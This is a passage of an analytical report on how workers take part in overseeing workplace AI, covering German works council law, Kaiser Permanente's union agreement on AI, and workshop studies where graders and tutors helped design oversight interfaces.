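Under German law, an employer needs the consent of the works council, a body that employees elect, for some decisions about workplace technology. If the two sides cannot agree, a committee with a neutral chair decides. This is more even than the arrangement in an American pilots' reporting programme, where the regulator's member decides if the panel cannot agree about a possible violation. British safety representatives and Norwegian shop stewards have no right comparable to the works council's. But that right exists to protect employees, and when an AI system fails, the harm may fall on patients or customers instead.

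### An elected body that cannot strike

Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. They vote by secret ballot every four years. A workplace with 20 voters gets one representative, and one with 1,200 gets 15. Agency workers can vote if their assignment lasts more than three months, which matters in hospitals that rely on agency nurses.

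The council is formally independent of the unions, although *Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024) describes close coordination between them. The council may not take industrial action against the employer, so it depends on its legal rights, whereas the union at the Örebro repair shop could threaten to hold up a project through its own strength.

Many German nurses fall outside the Act. Public bodies have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that some observers were surprised that the federal staff council law lacks AI provisions. The Act also exempts the charitable institutions of churches, which run many of the country's hospitals.

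### What needs consent

FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights* reports that a parliamentary commission called in 2020 for a "refresh of German labor rights" in response to AI. Parliament then amended the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use* dates the changes to 18 June 2021. Employers must now tell the council in due time about plans to use AI in working procedures and consult it early enough for its objections to influence the plans.

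The council can also bring in an outside expert to assess AI. It doesn't have to show that it needs one, as it must for other subjects, because the Act treats the expert as necessary. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details of the appointment. This right helps because few elected representatives can judge a vendor's claims about a model.

The power to refuse consent is older than the AI amendments and covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) describes this as any software that allows conclusions about behaviour or performance, which includes most software. An AI tool that records who used it and when would usually qualify.

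Here is how the Act could apply if a private hospital introduced AI alerts for sepsis:

| Subject | Council's say |
|---|---|
| The plan to use the alerts and their effect on nurses' work | Information and consultation |
| A log of which nurse dismissed which alert | Joint decision |
| Measures required by safety law to protect nurses' own health | Joint decision |
| Training, if the alerts make nurses' existing skills insufficient | Joint decision |
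| How thoroughly a nurse must check the patient before dismissing an alert | Usually no joint decision |

The last row is the core of an oversight rule. The Act requires consent to rules about employees' conduct, but German courts apply this to general order in the workplace, such as dress codes, not to instructions about how to do the job. A works council can therefore block the log of nurses' checks but usually cannot block the instruction to make them.

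The council still has some indirect influence. A hospital that needs its consent for the log may also be willing to discuss the checks. The council and the hospital decide jointly on training, so the council has a say in whether nurses learn to recognise a false alert.

### From refusal to a binding decision

Suppose the hospital wants the log to show nurses' names so that managers can find those who ignore alerts, but the council wants the log to be anonymous. The hospital may not introduce the log until they agree. If it does so anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

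Either side can then call in a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair or let the labour court appoint one. The members vote first without the chair. If they are tied, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. If one side refuses to take part, the rest of the committee can decide without it. The employer pays for the proceedings.

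The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. The council's refusal therefore blocks the employer only until it persuades someone neutral.

American miners' committees reverse this order, clearing the area first and answering to an arbitrator afterwards, which makes sense when a roof is about to fall. The German procedure suits a software launch that can wait, but it would be useless to a nurse who finds a dangerous fault mid-shift.

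The committee must consider the interests of the establishment and of the employees concerned. Nobody on it represents patients, who count only indirectly, through the hospital's interest in avoiding harm to them. In this dispute, both names and anonymity would affect patients. Names would help the hospital find a nurse who confirms every alert without looking, while anonymity would protect a nurse who rightly overrides one.

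An agreement on such a matter is also hard to undo. Either side can normally cancel it with three months' notice, but its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. This prevents an employer from quietly dropping a safeguard, but it could also keep an outdated rule in force after an update changes how the AI system fails.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

One of the first German court decisions on AI at work showed the limits of the council's power. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe how a global medical technology manufacturer let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court for a temporary injunction to prohibit the use of these tools and the publication of the guidelines.

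The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to a post on LexBlog, the court considered three possible grounds for joint decision (employees' conduct, monitoring technology and health protection) and found that none applied. Bird & Bird attribute the finding on monitoring to employees' using the tool voluntarily and only through a browser. The employer had no access to the private accounts, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. The guidelines covered how employees do their work, which an employer can decide alone.

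Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the decision to employers that provide no AI system of their own and only set rules for the optional use of private accounts. The headnote in Betriebs-Berater (2024), a law journal, is too broad because it says works councils have no right of joint decision when an employer permits ChatGPT and other AI. Higher courts also need not follow the decision, which a court of first instance made in urgent proceedings.

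The ruling is a reasonable reading of the law, but it creates an odd incentive. An employer that supplies a company account with usage records will probably need the council's consent. An employer that lets employees use their private accounts avoids that negotiation, but it also loses the records that would show what they entered and whether they checked the answers, so staff have less influence and their use of AI is harder to oversee.

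### An agreement on workforce analytics

German companies and councils have negotiated agreements on AI too. Molina and colleagues describe one at a corporate group with call centres, based on research by Doellgast and others. It was a pilot agreement on workforce analytics, software that analyses data about employees to help manage them. Its main provisions serve different purposes:

| Provision | Main purpose | Is it an oversight rule? |
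|---|---|---|
| The company may not use the software to monitor employees' performance or behaviour | Privacy and protection from discipline | No, it limits what the software may do |
| The software may not make decisions about individual employees without human supervision | Job protection and fair treatment | Yes |
| A joint expert group evaluates the use of the tools | Checking the system as a whole | Yes |
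| The company must be open about its use of personal data | Privacy | No |
| Employees can obtain information about algorithm-based decisions and challenge them | Fair treatment | Partly, because a challenge can expose an error |

The joint expert group is the most useful of these for safety because it can look for patterns that no single employee would see. How well the requirement for human supervision works depends on its details, since a manager who approves 200 shift changes in ten minutes is formally supervising the software but can't be checking each change carefully.

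The employees had good reason to want effective checks because, like the miners and unlike the nurses, they would be harmed by errors in this software. None of these provisions protects a customer who gets wrong advice from a chatbot, and the council would have had less reason to insist on one that did.

IBM Germany's framework agreement of 2020 sorts AI systems by their capacity to make decisions, prohibits automated decisions about people, and sets principles for transparency, non-discrimination and quality. An AI ethics council monitors the agreement and suggests improvements. Quality assurance could benefit customers as well as staff, but that depends largely on whether the council sees the systems' errors and can act on them.

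Works council members may also know little about a particular AI system, because they represent the whole workforce rather than the people who operate it. To address this, an agreement at the drug and chemicals company Merck includes employees without a council seat in committees and working groups. At Airbus, managers and council representatives form steering committees for individual projects and jointly decide which devices to introduce, where and when. Such arrangements could bring operators' knowledge into an oversight rule even where the law does not require it.

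### Overseers without a vote

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates human oversight directly but gives staff no vote on it. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must appoint competent overseers.

High-risk systems include those that allocate tasks to workers or evaluate their performance. An employer that introduces one must tell the affected workers and their representatives, but it doesn't have to ask them whether the planned checks are workable or get their agreement.

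The 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. German works councils' rights already apply, and the Act lets member states keep laws that are more favourable to workers. The Act and these rights can also reinforce each other, because from December 2027 an employer will have to provide competent overseers, and a works council may be able to insist on a say in their training.

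The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a larger role, but only at companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as food delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

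The directive also requires that overseers have the authority to override automated decisions, and it forbids platforms to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Boeing's authorised representatives would have benefited from such protection, and the AI Act has no equivalent for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Under the directive, workers' representatives help evaluate the system but cannot veto it.

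### Little evidence on safety or delay

The most relevant European study is one that Molina and colleagues wrote for EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. It examines whether worker participation reduces psychosocial risks, such as stress from constant surveillance, where AI helps manage people. They reviewed the literature and described six cases, using documents and one interview with a researcher.

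A Danish manufacturer in the study introduced robots, some carrying tools such as screwdrivers, that worked close to people. After workers complained about the danger, management used the robots for fewer tasks and in a more controlled setting. The company also had volunteers test smartwatches that assigned tasks, then gave the watches only to workers who wanted them. In a Swedish mine, unions accepted a system that tracked miners' positions for rescues, on the condition that it revealed names only in an emergency.

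These are sensible changes, and the Danish workers' complaint about the robots may well have prevented injuries. Unions can win good safeguards without a German-style right to refuse consent, as they did at the Swedish mine, where the employer was free to decide on new technology alone. The Swedish unions had an advantage, though, because both sides wanted a safer and more competitive mine.

Molina and colleagues conclude that participation can help prevent such risks. That is plausible, but none of their cases measures stress or injuries before and after the changes, or compares the workplace with a similar one. They also cite earlier research as showing that worker representation reduces psychosocial risks. One of the works they cite for this is subtitled "A problematic relationship?", so the literature may be less settled than they suggest. A Norwegian study in their review found that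 companies with union and safety representatives and data protection officers were more likely to have privacy safeguards in new technology. But privacy safeguards are not a measure of safety, and well-run companies may be more likely to have both these roles and the safeguards.

The evidence on technology adoption is no stronger. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, which belongs to Germany's union federation, the DGB, says in the headline of *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that companies with co-determination are more successful at digitalisation. In German usage, "co-determination" can also mean employee seats on a company's supervisory board, so the claim may have little to do with works councils.

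Evidence on delay comes mainly from people who advise employers. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns that councils' rights may significantly affect project timelines. This is credible because a dispute can involve negotiations, a disagreement over who should be chair, and a hearing. But a law firm's warning doesn't show how often projects are late or by how much. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) acknowledges that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and workplaces are rare.

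### Employers want faster decisions

German employers called for reform in September 2026. Tageblatt's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports that they find much of the process too slow and think some of the councils' rights go too far. According to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), they want to limit and speed up councils' involvement in certain cases to give employers more freedom in crises and when restructuring.

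According to CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, works councils often resist helpful functions because they are labelled "artificial intelligence", such as Microsoft Copilot's document summaries and meeting minutes. The firm adds that Germany's highest courts have yet to settle many questions about the councils' right over monitoring technology. Employers therefore may not know whether they need consent until a dispute has begun.

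Researchers sympathetic to the unions partly agree. Krzywdzinski and colleagues, whose work Molina and colleagues summarise, find that councils rely heavily on outside support and tend to be conservative and defensive about AI. They argue that a council can shape a new technology effectively only where the council is strong and management trusts it, and that many companies lack those conditions. In Britain and Canada, too, a legal right achieved little without training and willing managers.

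The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the employers' proposals, dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. A better reply than refusal is that existing law already offers ways to save time. The two sides can set up a permanent conciliation committee and agree on a permanent AI expert to avoid arguing about appointments in every dispute. They can also settle general principles once, as IBM did. Employers' groups evidently see some value in such agreements. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), from the Bavarian business association vbw, is a template for one, and *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the digital industry's association Bitkom, is a guide to drawing them up.

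The harm from a delay depends on the system. Six months of negotiation over an alert that detects sepsis early could lead to deaths, but a delay could also protect patients from a tool that doesn't work. Works councils are not well placed to judge whether a tool works, because their task is to look after employees. A hospital could reduce the conflict by trying the tool on a few wards during the negotiations, with the council's consent, and sharing the results with both sides.

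Some supporters of the councils also doubt that negotiations in individual companies are enough. Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to limit AI's risks to their colleagues, but that standards above company level will be indispensable. In December 2026 the national employer and union federations agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that they could not agree on the role of co-determination.

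## Kaiser Permanente's agreement with its unions on AI

German law gives works councils a say over workplace technology. American workers have no such councils, so they usually need a union contract to get a say in how their employer uses AI. One of the most ambitious of these contracts is between Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that insures and treats patients, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive effort by a major health care employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of AI decisions.

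Kaiser has 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of those employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. The two sides agreed on an AI article in August 2025 after more than 150 hours of talks. The article gives staff more ways to be heard but no way to stop an AI system. There is no evidence yet on whether it makes patients safer.

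### 150 hours of talks

Kaiser and its unions already had experience working together, having formed a partnership in 1997 after several strikes and a period of fierce competition. An early agreement protects employees from layoffs when technology changes their work. That protection probably made the AI talks easier, because the unions did not have to spend them defending jobs.

A subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something instead of just making demands. The facilitators gave the example of people who want the same orange and should find out what each needs it for before arguing over who gets it. The members also heard from Kaiser's head of AI, a doctor who had worked on introducing surgical robots and a psychologist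 who studies how AI affects people's work.

Union members told most of the stories about tools that had added paperwork or disrupted care, and some of these stories surprised managers. Kochan and colleagues suggest this was because few of the managers were closely involved in clinical work. Few of them chose Kaiser's technology either, and some union members wondered who did. That is a serious weakness, as it was in management's project groups at the Örebro repair shop.

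### When does "early" begin?

Both sides wanted staff involved early, but they meant different things by it. The unions wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a tool. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser started planning how to introduce a tool.

Suppose nurses on a ward keep missing signs of sepsis. If Kaiser asks them at the first stage, they might reply that the ward needs another nurse at night, or that vital signs reach the record too late for any alert to help. If Kaiser first asks them at the second stage, they can only discuss who should respond to the alert and how. That may be early enough to write a workable oversight rule, since people need to know a tool before deciding how to check it. But if the tool cannot show why it raised an alert, no rule written afterwards will let nurses check the reason.

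Managers objected partly for practical reasons. Kaiser's regions and departments make many technology decisions separately, some of the information is confidential, and union representatives are busy. One manager also warned that promising to involve staff at "inception" could lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start in many places. That is a fair objection to the word "inception", but the contract could have named a moment that is easier to check, such as the signing of a purchase agreement.

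The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. This is a concern for oversight, because a company that cannot list its AI tools is unlikely to know who is checking each one.

Union members suggested joining the committees that already dealt with technology. Managers objected that these committees handled financial and confidential matters and needed specialist knowledge. Both sides accepted that seats on the committees would not be enough to get workers involved sooner, but the seats would still have put workers closer to the decisions than the arrangement they got.

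### What the text lets staff do

*AI and Technology* (2025), the final article between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, promises staff input into a technology "lifecycle", which "may include" stages from identifying problems to evaluation, but it does not use the word "inception". It creates a national task force of five union and five management members to provide that input.

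| Subject | What the article provides | Degree of say |
|---|---|---|
| AI planned for two or more of Kaiser's regions | The task force shares information, discusses the plans and can make recommendations | Information and consultation |
| AI planned for one region | The task force may agree to review it if it is large | Depends mainly on the local contract |
| New AI that monitors productivity or performance | Kaiser informs the union | Information |
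| New uses for AI in a department | Joint teams of workers and managers propose ideas | Consultation |
| Overruling an AI system | People can intervene "as appropriate" | No procedure |
| Stopping an AI system | Nothing | None |

The article gives the task force no power to approve, delay or stop a system. It doesn't require Kaiser to respond to a recommendation, whereas Ontario's employers must respond to their safety committees in writing. It also sets no procedure for handling disagreements between the five union members and the five managers.

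The unions keep the rights in their local contracts because task force discussions do not replace local notice and bargaining. A local union could still fight a tool, but it would have to rely on those rights.

The article comes closest to an oversight rule in its statement of values, under which AI is to complement clinical judgement and professional practice, with human evaluation and the ability to intervene. The negotiators settled an argument over the word "override" with this wording. Managers had pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, which implied that they could overrule an AI system. Union members asked about staff without a licence, and the negotiators added "professional practice" to cover them. But the article does not specify who decides when intervention is appropriate, what staff should record or whether an override can count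 against them.

The duty to announce monitoring tools is also weak. Kaiser must inform the union "per local practice", with no minimum notice period, and the duty covers only new tools. If the union thinks Kaiser has broken this promise, it can use only the dispute procedure in the local contract, not the national one. A German works council could refuse consent to such a tool.

The negotiators seem to have softened another commitment. A drafting note left in the version of 22 August 2025 records a plan to move the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" out of the paragraph on the ethical use of AI. These subjects are now in a list of things the task force may discuss, which gives little protection to a nurse who fears discipline for overruling an AI system.

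Faster adoption is one of the article's goals. Its expected outcomes include "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation" of AI. It also mentions better patient care, but it contains no measure of errors or harm, and the task force is to develop its own methods for assessing whether the arrangement works. The goal of faster adoption was not necessarily a concession by the unions, which had argued that involving workers early would prevent delays later. But a task force that is supposed to speed up AI adoption may find it awkward to recommend a pause.

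The unions described the result to their members in stronger terms. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) promises frontline workers a voice "at every stage" and guardrails against bias, misuse and unaccountable monitoring. Kochan and colleagues admire the agreement but concede that its statement of values creates no clear, enforceable guardrails, which fits the text better.

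Some critics on the left think the task force will make matters worse. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan source that opposes the whole partnership, argues that the task force draws the unions further into management. This concern is similar to the "company capture" of safety committees in Canada. Union representatives told the subgroup that they could help calm workers' fears about AI, and the task force is supposed to promote the value of partnership on technology. Union leaders who have vouched for a tool may find it harder to criticise later.

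### Ideas from 3,500 teams

The article also relies on Kaiser's unit-based teams, in which workers, managers and often doctors from the same department meet regularly to improve the department's work. Kochan and colleagues count more than 3,500 active teams, and Kaiser Permanente's *2025 Alliance National Bargaining Facts at a Glance* lists more than 3,800. The teams are to get training in innovation and a better database for tracking their projects, so that good ideas from one clinic can spread to others.

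These teams are more promising for safety than the task force because they include people who use the tools every day. However, under the article, their role is to propose new uses of technology, not to report its failures. The planned database changes would capture "tech innovation opportunities", but the article doesn't mention false alerts or missed patients. Recording those too would take little extra work and might reveal a fault that looks like bad luck in any single department.

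The subgroup left the task force to decide how a team's warning would reach it. The subgroup had considered using Kaiser's regional councils of managers and union representatives, but thought the councils were too busy and worked too differently from one another.

Another part of the contract may do more for oversight than the AI article. It strengthens "just culture", an approach that treats errors mainly as reasons to fix the system rather than to blame someone. According to the Alliance's summary, Kaiser and the unions must agree on any change to the just culture standards. The unions are only consulted, however, on the AI systems that may contribute to errors. If the protection holds in practice, nurses could safely report alerts they had wrongly followed or ignored, much as American pilots report their own mistakes.

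### Strikes, ratification and a deadline

The AI article was then on hold until a pay dispute ended. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025. On 26 January 2026 about 31,000 nurses and other specialists in California and Hawaii walked out, and Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reports that they accused Kaiser of refusing to bargain in good faith. Kaiser abandoned the national talks early in 2026 and dealt with each local union instead.

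The strike ended in late February, and the unions accepted a pay rise of 21.5% over four years, which Kaiser had first offered in October. On 16 April, Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced that the unions had ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 employees. The two sides added the AI article to each local agreement. The article may have survived because both sides valued it, or because it was too small a concession for Kaiser to fight over.

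The article required the two sides to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification. Counting from Kaiser's announcement, the deadline was mid-August 2026 at the latest. It is unclear whether they met it. In July, Kochan and colleagues wrote about the launch as still to come. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in late September, describes a task force that "set enterprise-wide AI strategy". But that piece summarises the July report, so its past tense is not evidence that the task force has met. It also overstates the task force's role, which is to discuss strategy and make recommendations. No recommendation from the task force seems to have become public.

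The future of the partnership behind the task force is uncertain too. After the strikes, Kaiser and the unions agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" the partnership.

### Does frontline input improve outcomes?

The executive summary of the MIT report includes the unqualified claim that early and genuine frontline engagement "improves outcomes". Claude, an AI system, wrote the first draft of that summary, and the researchers edited it. In the main text, it is only a "working assumption" of the negotiators that AI is more likely to bring benefits if workers' insights shape key decisions.

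Kochan and colleagues could not test this assumption, because they studied a negotiation and finished before the agreement could have changed much. They have no figures on errors or harm to patients, and they did not compare Kaiser with a health system that lacks such an agreement.

The negotiators read in an article about Duke University's health system that frontline resistance can stall an AI tool if staff see little benefit and more work. When Kaiser introduced electronic medical records, union members trained as "peer advisors" became trusted sources of help for their colleagues. These are good reasons to involve staff if the aim is to get a tool used. But wide use does not guarantee safety, as Ontario's experience with the surgical checklist showed.

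Kochan also helped shape the process he later studied. In late 2024 he presented a framework for involving workers in technology decisions, first to union leaders and then to a joint meeting with managers. He also suggested the kind of subgroup that the two sides later formed. During the talks, the researchers' role was to observe and not advise, although Kochan repeated his presentation at both sides' request. The negotiators then used his framework to write the article's section on employee voice. The researchers disclose all of this, but it would be natural for them to think well of an agreement based partly on their own ideas.

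They sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report. The report is therefore a good record of what people argued in the joint sessions, but it is less reliable on why managers resisted.

Others have since made the report's findings sound firmer than they are. According to the report, union representatives claimed during the talks that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them, and managers seemed to accept this. MIT Sloan presents the claim as something the researchers found. Kaiser quotes the report's phrase "breakthrough agreement" on its policy page, *Artificial intelligence*.

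Kochan and colleagues point out that adding the article to every local contract creates opportunities for local experiments. Kaiser could use these to make the comparison missing from the checklist studies. It could randomly assign some hospitals to let their unit-based teams help write the rule for a new alert, and others to use a rule that managers wrote.

### Other unions at the same company

Unions outside the Alliance have been more confrontational. In 2024 the California Nurses Association, which represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses, demanded a part in "every step" of decisions to deploy AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses protest AI at Kaiser Permanente*. In September 2026, when The Almanac covered its plans to picket 22 Kaiser facilities, the union was still asking for a role in how Kaiser tests and introduces AI.

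The union's contract already requires Kaiser to notify it of new technology, but the union told The Markup that it sometimes gets no notice. It now asks nurses to report any new technology they see. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group since 2018, runs a similar campaign because it believes management too often introduces AI quietly. Kaiser could also fail to tell the Alliance about monitoring tools, even though the Alliance has a right to be told.

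Yet the nurses' association has helped to stop two tools, at least for now. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing software that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice on advice calls. Nurses signed a petition against it, and the tests ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the software back. The association also stopped a pilot programme to watch over confused patients with cameras instead of nurses. Kaiser declined to discuss the empathy software, so it is uncertain how much the petition mattered. Both tools threatened the nurses' own interests, which gave the union a strong reason to fight them. Still, the Alliance's task force has no formal power to stop a tool.

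A nurse who represents colleagues in performance meetings told The Markup that some of them had received lower scores for going against software recommendations. If this is common, it would weaken human oversight, whatever the written rule requires. Kaiser replied that its call-centre tools support quality assurance and that people review them.

Call-centre nurses cannot tell whether the pressure on them harms patients, because their contact with a patient ends when the call does. A 2024 request for state records found no patient complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls. This is only weak evidence that patients are not harmed, because a patient who got poor advice on a short call may never connect the advice to the call's length.

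The evidence on Kaiser's system for spotting hospital patients whose condition is getting worse has a similar gap. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported in 2024 that the company credits the programme with saving about 500 lives a year. A leader of the nurses' association said that the tool raised inaccurate alarms and missed some patients. Both claims could be true, and a joint body with access to patient records could count the missed cases. This would be a useful first job for the Alliance's task force.

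Kaiser's therapists in Northern California have struggled to get any agreement on AI. They asked for contract wording that AI would not "replace" humans in mental health care, and by December 2025 Kaiser had refused, according to KQED. About 2,400 of them struck for a day in March 2026, joined by more than 23,000 nurses. Kaiser denied the union's claim that it was replacing therapists and said that AI would not make care decisions, Newsday reported. That June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that the talks were going to mediation after the union rejected its AI proposal. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) argues that Kaiser's demands would leave clinicians with no say in its model of care.

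The therapists' complaints also concern patients. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes a team in Walnut Creek that decides what care people need and how soon. The team shrank from nine clinicians to three in just over three years, while automated tools took over some of its work. On a typical day, up to a third of one clinician's calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Several Kaiser workers report dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. These accounts deserve an investigation, but because the staff cuts and the automation happened at the same time, we can't tell from the accounts alone which caused the harm.

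### Proposals for a right to bargain

Kaiser discussed the choice and design of AI with its unions partly because it was willing to. American labour law requires employers to bargain with unions on some subjects, called mandatory subjects, and lets them refuse on others. Kochan and colleagues treat the AI talks as an example of talks that an employer can refuse.

Screenwriters' and actors' unions won firmer terms on AI in industry-wide agreements in 2023, after two long strikes. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the Kaiser agreement pays less attention to guardrails for employees, perhaps because local contracts cover them. Nurses at the University of California secured safeguards on AI in a tentative agreement, according to National Nurses United's *UC registered nurses announce tentative agreement*.

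Some American think tanks want to make it harder for employers to refuse to bargain. The Center for American Progress' *State and local policymakers can raise standards and build power for workers* proposes that states make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining for public-sector unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, backs bills such as the PRO Act, which would strengthen bargaining rights more generally. Such laws would get more employers to bargain, but the BioButton talks at UC Davis showed that employers who are required to bargain still don't have to agree to what a union proposes.

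The institute also argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and what protections they need. This is a strong argument for giving them a say over their jobs, but it doesn't follow that they are best placed to decide how to protect patients.

According to The Markup, a California bill that lawmakers were considering in 2026 would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override an automated recommendation, and would require health care providers to give employees a list of automated systems once a year. The Alliance's negotiators had pressed Kaiser on both subjects but got neither an inventory nor an explicit right to override. A state law would also cover hospitals that have no union.

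## Workshops in which overseers design AI oversight

Kaiser's agreement gives staff a forum for discussing AI but does not specify how to check it. In two recent research projects, people who check an AI system helped design the checks, using methods that go back to the Nordic unions' mock-ups. Both projects were small, and they recorded how the work felt but not how many of the AI's errors people caught.

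### Twelve graders and 82 answers

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers. All had graded student work, but not with AI.

Each group met twice, for two hours each time. At the first meeting, participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, which an OpenAI model had already graded. They had 20 minutes to check the grades using a sample solution, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human overseer.

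Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, since they still had to read and assess everything, and preferred to check a selection. They differed on which answers to select. Some favoured answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others favoured those from students who had narrowly failed, or answers that were easy or fun to check.

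An overseer's choice of which AI-graded answers to check determines which errors go unnoticed. One computer science student concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students the AI might have wrongly failed and enjoyed the work more, reasoning that extra points do no harm to the person who gets them. This rule is kind, but if every overseer followed it, nobody would notice an AI that passed people who had not learned the subject, which in a nursing exam would put patients at risk.

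### What the graders asked for

The groups wanted to know exactly what their role was, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. At the second meeting they built paper mock-ups of a screen meant to meet these needs. All four groups added ways to sort or filter the student answers. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, and one added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. Another group depicted the AI as a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

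Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART, a model from organisational psychology of what makes a job satisfying and sustainable. The result is a list of 12 points for designers:

| Quality of the work | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The AI's average confidence for each exercise |
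| Autonomous | Choice of when to check; choice of how to check | Tools for sorting and grouping answers |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI | A way to share interesting answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear split between human and AI tasks | Asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting it by hand |

The researchers offer these as points for reflection and warn that some of them conflict. For example, an AI that seems human may provide company but also make its overseer less critical.

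Nobody tested whether any of the mock-ups helped people catch more errors. Faas and colleagues also do not report how many wrong grades the participants found in their 20 minutes, so there is no baseline for comparison. They think the most important next step is to measure users' psychological responses and satisfaction with the task.

They expect better oversight because motivated people should do the job more carefully. That is plausible, but they also cite a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, and control over their own attention, so a well-motivated grader could still miss a mistake. The missing accept button shows why a test is necessary. Removing it might discourage people from approving grades without reading them, but it would also remove the record of which answers anyone had looked at.

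### Eight tutors over a semester

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by partly the same team, studied oversight in a real job. For three months, the researchers accompanied the eight tutors of a university statistics course whose 159 students did exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five of the students' chats a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved.

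The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers gave them a new interface with a filter for choosing chats, for instance by length, and a page for sharing chats with other tutors. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the most stimulating chats, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

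The filter in effect let each overseer write a small oversight rule about what to check. Whether such a rule improves oversight depends on where the errors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the chats are long and half are short, and that the assistant makes a serious mistake in 10% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones. In 100 chats, a tutor would come across about six serious mistakes by reviewing at random, ten by picking only long chats, and two by picking only short chats to fill the weekly quota quickly. All three tutors might be equally pleased with the filter, so their satisfaction would not show whether it improved oversight.

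The study cannot show whether the filter helped, because it had no comparison group and reports no count of errors caught. The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks, too short a time to know whether they would have tired of it.

The tutors wanted less freedom in one respect. They asked for a shared standard because they did not know what the assistant was supposed to do, and one noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can help people discuss such a standard but cannot provide it, so the teaching team or the organisation responsible has to set it. Similarly, nurses in a hospital may know best which checks are feasible, but somebody accountable has to define what counts as an error. Without that definition, nobody can tell how many errors the nurses missed.

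### Trust and attention

People who supervise automation tend to trust it too much, and their attention drifts when little seems to go wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

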